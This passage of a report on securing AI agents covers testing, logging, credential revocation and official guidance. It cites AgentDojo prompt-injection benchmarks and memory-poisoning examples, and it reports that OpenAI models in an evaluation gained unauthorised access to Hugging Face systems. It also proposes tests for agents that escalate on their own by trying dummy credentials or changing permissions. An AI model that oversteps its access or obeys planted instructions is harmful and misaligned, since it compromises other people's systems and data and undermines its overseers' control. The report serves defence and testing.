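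Leakage depended much more on the sender model than on the receiver model. Average leakage ranged from about 0.9% to 4.0% across senders, but only from 2.3% to 2.6% across receivers. A company therefore gains little by vetting the other side's model, and more by choosing its own agent's model carefully and limiting what that agent knows before the conversation starts.

### Agents from different organisations

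*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* divides deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest, one organisation runs every agent and can change any of them. In federated systems, several organisations accept common rules, but none can control the others' agents. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority. The deploying organisation can implement fewer of the necessary controls itself at each successive tier.

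The table applies this to the designs above.

| Design | Inside one organisation | Between organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking authority | Possible now with token exchange, if the administrator configures it | Each side must recognise the other's tokens and give the permissions in them the same meaning |
| Signed record of the chain | Possible now, at least as a list of agents in a token | Formats for agents are still mostly drafts |
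| Rules sent with facts | A research result that relied on lists written by hand | The receiving organisation has to choose to honour the lists |
| Grouping by privilege | Available in products such as Now Assist | Each organisation can group only its own agents |

SEAgent, which tracks information across agents, is also a research design. It needs to observe every agent on the path, which a supplier is unlikely to allow.

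Until common standards exist, a company can treat another organisation's agent like an outside person. It can issue the agent a token from its own authorisation server, limit that token to a few narrow tools, and check every call on its own side. For example, a supplier's agent that books deliveries only needs to see free slots and reserve one, whatever authority it has in the supplier's own systems. When the company sends information to the supplier's agent, it should include only facts it is willing to let the supplier keep. The company's software cannot enforce rules attached to a message once the supplier has received it, so those rules depend on the contract between them.

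## Testing the boundaries and cutting off access when they fail

An organisation should test the limits that its own software enforces before giving the agent access to real data. The tests should show that the system blocks forbidden actions and disclosures but still allows permitted work. They should also show that someone notices a failure and can stop the agent before it does much harm.

### What to measure

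Three rates cover refusals and permitted work:

attack success rate = attacks that reach their goal ÷ attacks attempted

task success rate = tasks completed correctly ÷ tasks attempted

false refusal rate = permitted actions refused ÷ permitted actions proposed

The rates of attack success, task completion and false refusal mean little separately, since a system that refuses every call stops every attack but completes no tasks. Suppose a company tests its refund agent with 200 attacks and 100 ordinary requests, and the ordinary requests lead to 1,000 calls that the policy should allow. Two attacks succeed (1%), the agent completes 90 requests (90%), and the policy check wrongly refuses 30 of the calls (3%). There are more refusals than failed requests because the agent can often find another permitted way to complete a request. But at 10,000 such calls a day, the check would wrongly refuse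 300, and staff would soon ask someone to turn it off.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a breach. If an agent opens a restricted file but leaves its contents out of the answer, a test that examines only the answer will miss the improper access. Test attacks should include ordinary requests that the user has no right to make, such as an employee asking for everyone's salary.

### AgentDojo and the tests that followed

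AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, measures security and usefulness on the same tasks. Its first version paired every task with every attack goal in the same setting:

| Setting | Tasks | Attack goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

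For each combination, the benchmark plants an instruction in something the agent reads. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the agent did the user's task, the attacker's, or both. (A later version has eight more office goals, which brings the total to the 949 attacks in some of the studies above.)

AgentDojo measures task success with and without attacks, and the attack success rate. It captures false refusals only indirectly, as lower task success when no attack is present. Siu and colleagues cite a prompt injection detector that reduced successful attacks by 86% on AgentDojo but also cut task success from 69.0% to 41.5%.

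The attacks are fixed texts, and some recent models resist all or nearly all of them, so a good score now says little about a strong model. Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover some of what AgentDojo leaves out:

| What AgentDojo leaves out | Newer tests that cover it |
|---|---|
| Leaks that no attacker prompts | CI-Work, AgentCIScope |
| Variation between runs of one task | AgentCIScope, which ran each task five times |
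| Personal facts in stored memory | CIMemories |
| Replies that several people will read | MuPPET |
| An attacker who fully controls the agent | The tests of Sapien and Flowsh |

### What 629 trials without a breach can show

Suppose an agent gets through n independent trials without a breach. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

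(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3.0. For 629 trials, the bound is 3/629, or 0.48%. If the true rate were higher than that, at least 95% of such tests would have found a breach. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out a rate as high as 0.48%.

At 10,000 comparable actions a day, that rate would still permit about 48 breaches. The next table shows how slowly the bound improves.

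| Trials without a breach | 95% upper bound | Breaches a day it permits, at 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 629 | 0.48% | 48 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single breach in 629 trials would raise the bound to about 0.75%, or 75 breaches a day.

These figures assume that the actions are independent and comparable to the test trials. Every trial contained an attack, but most office actions don't. If one action in 1,000 involves hostile text, 10,000 actions include ten such actions, and the bound permits about one breach every three weeks.

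AgentDojo's 629 combinations aren't fully independent either, because they reuse 27 attack goals. If a defence treats each goal the same way in every task, the 629 runs provide little more information than 27 trials, for which the bound is about 11%. Testing new kinds of attack therefore usually provides more information than repeating old ones.

### Why the bound fails against an opponent who adapts

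The calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble a random sample of those in the test, but an attacker looks for a message that works and then reuses it. A defence that fails on one message in a million would probably pass 30,000 random trials. Once an attacker found such a message, the defence could fail every time. Most of the published defences that researchers have tested against adaptive attacks have failed.

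Attackers who keep trying are more likely to get through, even if they learn nothing from failed attempts. If each attempt has a 0.48% chance of success, 145 independent attempts give about an even chance of at least one breach.

It therefore makes sense to test the enforcing software separately from the model. A tester can replace the model with a script that proposes each forbidden call, as though an attacker already controlled the agent. If the file service refuses to give Tom's purchasing agent a personnel letter because the agent lacks permission to read it, the wording of a planted email makes no difference. The tester can then learn more from trying each forbidden route once than from trying thousands of prompts.

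A test script covers only the escalation routes its author thought of, and a later configuration change can reopen a closed route. The organisation should rerun the script after every change to the agent's tools, tokens or policies.

### Leaks that appear only in a later session

Siu and colleagues argue that most benchmarks cannot detect leaks across sessions because they clear the agent's memory between tasks. In one such leak, an assistant stores one user's grocery budget and later mentions it to another user.

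They also object that benchmarks don't specify who has logged in, what the user has authorised, or which information flows the organisation permits. Without those facts, nobody can tell whether a disclosure was improper.

Some breaches take several steps. In one example, an agent copies a sensitive file into a code repository and later opens the repository to everyone. Each step may serve a different task, so the test has to check who can read the file at the end.

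CIMemories fills part of this gap, but its researchers supplied the stored facts, so it doesn't test what an agent decides to save. It also doesn't test whether the software keeps one user's memory separate from another user's.

### A test with two accounts

An organisation can test its own system with two dummy users. Suppose Leila is allowed to open a dummy file and Marcus is not. The file contains a unique reference number and an invented fact that appears nowhere else, such as a plan to move a depot to "Quillmere Lane".

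1. Leila asks the agent to summarise the file, then ends the session. The tester leaves the agent's memory, search index and stored answers as they would be in normal use.
2. Marcus starts a new session and asks ordinary questions that the fact would help to answer, such as where the company's depots will be next year.
3. The tester searches Marcus's answers, the arguments of every tool call and anything the agent saved. A search for the reference number finds exact copies, but somebody also has to read the text for paraphrases.
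4. Leila asks the same questions in a new session.
5. An administrator removes Leila's access to the file, and Leila asks again.

| Who asks | Correct result | Likely cause of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | No trace of the plan | Shared memory, index or stored answers |
| Leila, with access | The agent reports the plan | The separation blocks permitted work |
| Leila, without access | No trace of the plan | Memory keeps copies after permission ends |

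The last row is a policy choice, because Leila was entitled to read the file the first time. If an organisation lets an agent's memory keep a file's contents after the user loses access to the file, that should at least be a deliberate decision.

The tester should also ask Marcus's questions on a copy of the system that has never held the file, to rule out a lucky guess. It is also important to repeat the test. By the formula above, 300 independent runs without a leak give an upper bound of 1% on the leak rate.

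A variation of this test uses a single account and can detect whether the agent carries information from one purpose to another. The tester puts a dummy credential in a test project, asks the agent to fix a fault there, and a few days later requests an unrelated check on the live system. The credential gives no access, but any attempt to use it raises an alert. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident lists similar "deception-based tripwires" among the company's new detection measures.

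### Escalation without an attacker

Some tests should contain no hostile text. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that models built for long tasks have more opportunities to take unwanted actions because they persist. During limited internal use, one such model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. It also began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

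A simple way to test whether an agent persists when blocked is to ask it to save a report in a folder where it has no write permission, and leave a dummy credential in a nearby file. The agent should report the problem. If it tries the credential or changes the folder's permissions, it has escalated without anyone prompting it to.

There is no sound public count of how often this happens. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells data security software, and we can't calculate a frequency without knowing how many tasks agents performed. Cases like Meta's in March, where an employee acted on an agent's bad advice, are also hard to classify.

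In the survey of organisations that Zorz describes, three in four reported at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval, and similar shares had seen one access data it shouldn't have or start an action nobody had approved. Organisations can report only what they notice, so these shares may be too low.

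### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal evaluation gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

OpenAI's technical report sets out its response. Some measures were already in force when it appeared, while others were still under way.

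| Area | OpenAI's change | State at the time of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | No direct or indirect access for high-risk work | In force |
| Other outgoing connections | Only approved destinations | Under way |
| Running code | High-risk code runs in a virtual machine, behind two separate layers of network limits | Required |
| Supporting services | Isolate, restrict or replace those that agents can reach | Under way |
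| Stopping work | Tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent or task type | In development |
| Incident response | Severity levels, and clear authority to pause work and approve its return | In development |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern. For the most serious alerts, the responsible teams should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

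If a company allows 30 minutes for the alert and another 30 for the decision, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could take about 400 more before it is paused. Clear violations should therefore stop the agent automatically, with a person deciding afterwards whether to restart it.

OpenAI went further in October, when it said it would no longer let its most capable models, known as frontier models, use the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. According to its *Safety* page, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on 9 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published nine days later, describes protections from training through to deployment, including sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

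Most companies don't run evaluations of this kind and won't need all these measures. But any company can reduce permanent permissions, put two independent limits on its riskiest agents, and decide in advance who may stop them.

### What a log must hold

Suppose a supplier, Harlow Ltd, phones to ask why a payment hasn't arrived. The company finds that its purchasing agent changed the supplier's bank details, and needs to know how that happened. A useful log entry might look like this:

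```
TIME        30 November, 14:02:11
USER        Tom
AGENT       Purchasing agent, version 12, session 8841
TOKEN       Number 7f3a, may edit suppliers, expires 14:15
ACTION      Change bank account
ARGUMENTS   supplier = Harlow Ltd    from email 5520
            account  = ending 9026   from email 5520
RECIPIENT   Supplier database
DECISION    Allowed; approved by Tom at 14:01:58
RESULT      Account changed
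```

The log's user field records who had authority, and its agent field records who acted. The token number lets investigators find everything else the agent did with the same token. The log should never contain the token itself, because anyone who read the log could then use it. The recipient field shows where data went, which matters most when the action sends a message.

The source of each argument is the most useful field here, because it leads investigators to email 5520, which came from outside the company. They can then search for every other action that drew on that email. The source is also the hardest field to fill in. Siu and colleagues describe working out which inputs caused a model's action as an open research problem. Software can match a copied account number to the email that contained it, but if the text was reworded, the software may have to list everything in the context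 window as a possible source.

The log should include reads and refusals as well as changes. An agent can search a whole mailbox without altering anything, and repeated refusals may be the earliest sign of trouble. The agent must not be able to edit the log. Access to the log also needs limits, because a log that copies every email in full would give its readers access to everyone's mail. Storing references to the emails instead of copies avoids most of this problem.

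Many organisations overestimate how well they can reconstruct what their AI systems did. In the survey Zorz reports, 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% could audit every action.

### Cutting off access across services

Stopping the agent's program doesn't cancel its credentials, and cancelling one token may leave others working. A company should prepare a list of every credential from its map of the agent's reach, then work through it in this order:

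1. Stop the agent and its scheduled jobs, and block its calls at the gateway if there is one.
2. Revoke its refresh tokens first, and then its current access tokens.
3. Revoke any tokens that it obtained through token exchange or passed to other agents.
4. Cancel separate credentials at each service, such as passwords, keys and browser sessions.
5. Try each old credential with a harmless request and confirm that the service refuses it.

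The last step matters because some services check a token's signature and expiry without checking with the authorisation server that it is still valid. If the company revokes the purchasing agent's token at 14:05, such a service may keep accepting it until it expires at 14:15. With a token that lasts 24 hours, the delay could last most of a day. Connected services are also easy to overlook. After the Drift thefts, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens for Salesforce, but Google did not revoke those for the email connection until eight days later.

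Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a broader response. The company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also changed its alerts so that serious signals reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, and advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity. Replacing more credentials than the evidence requires interrupts legitimate work, but it is sensible when the logs may not show everything an intruder read.

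A company can practise all of this with a dummy agent. A tester makes a harmless forbidden request and records when someone notices, when someone stops the agent, and when a service last accepts one of its credentials. The time from the request to that last acceptance measures how well the company contains a failure.

### Data already copied into memory

Revoking access doesn't remove what the agent has already copied. In the notation of the earlier definition of leakage, L(x) is the set of sources of an item x. If the agent improperly read a record d, the company has to find every stored item for which

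d ∈ L(x)

These items may include summaries, saved answers, passages in a search index and notes in other agents' memories. If the software labels data with its sources, it can find them automatically. Otherwise, restoring the memory from a copy made before the incident may be safest, although this also loses legitimate notes added since. Investigators should take a sealed copy of the current memory before changing it.

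Clean-up should also remove any text an attacker has planted in the agent's memory. Siu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a malicious document and stores a false note that a user has temporary administrator privileges. If the note remains after the clean-up, the agent may act on it once the company restores access. The system that manages permissions should make every access decision, without relying on the agent's memory.

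A company can't delete copies that have left its control, but it can ask recipients to delete them, and it can tell the people affected. If the copies include a password or key, the company can replace it so that the leaked one no longer works. If someone has used the data to train a model, clearing the agent's memory won't remove the data from that model, and the company may have to stop using the model.

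Before reconnecting the agent, the company should repeat the two-account test with a new marker and search the memory for the old material. It can then restore permissions one at a time.

### What OWASP and government agencies ask of operators

In December 2025, OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The third entry, "Identity and Privilege Abuse", covers agents that act beyond their intended scope, for example by using leaked credentials. A summary by the security company Aikido, *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, also includes confused deputies and unlimited delegation between agents under this entry.

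On 1 May 2026, CISA published the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guidance groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued further advice on monitoring and limits.

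| Matter | OWASP's list, in Aikido's summary | Official guidance of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks to allow | Permissions limited to each task | Low-risk tasks, with gradual deployment |
| Identity | Separate identities and short-lived credentials | Strong identity management |
| Checking actions | Authorisation of every action | Strict privilege controls and human oversight |
| Monitoring | Not part of the advice on privilege abuse | Logs, alerts and possibly live monitoring |
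| When something fails | Not part of the advice on privilege abuse | Ways to halt the agent and reverse its actions |

OWASP's list and the official guidance complement each other. The list is more useful to engineers who configure tokens and policy checks, while the guidance also covers the manager's decision whether to deploy an agent at all. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that the agencies advise against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and would ideally limit them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

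Taken literally, that would rule out an assistant that reads staff mail and customer records, the kind many companies want. A company that goes ahead anyway can follow the Australian Signals Directorate's (2026) advice to deploy gradually, starting with read-only access to harmless files and adding each permission only after the tests above.

Current practice falls far short of the agencies' advice. In the survey that Zorz reports, roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system without anyone checking its work, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Nandakumara, the Illumio executive, argues that the business leader who approved an agent's use should answer for its results, while the head of security should answer for its access and for how quickly someone can stop it. He would not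 allow an agent into production without a named owner.
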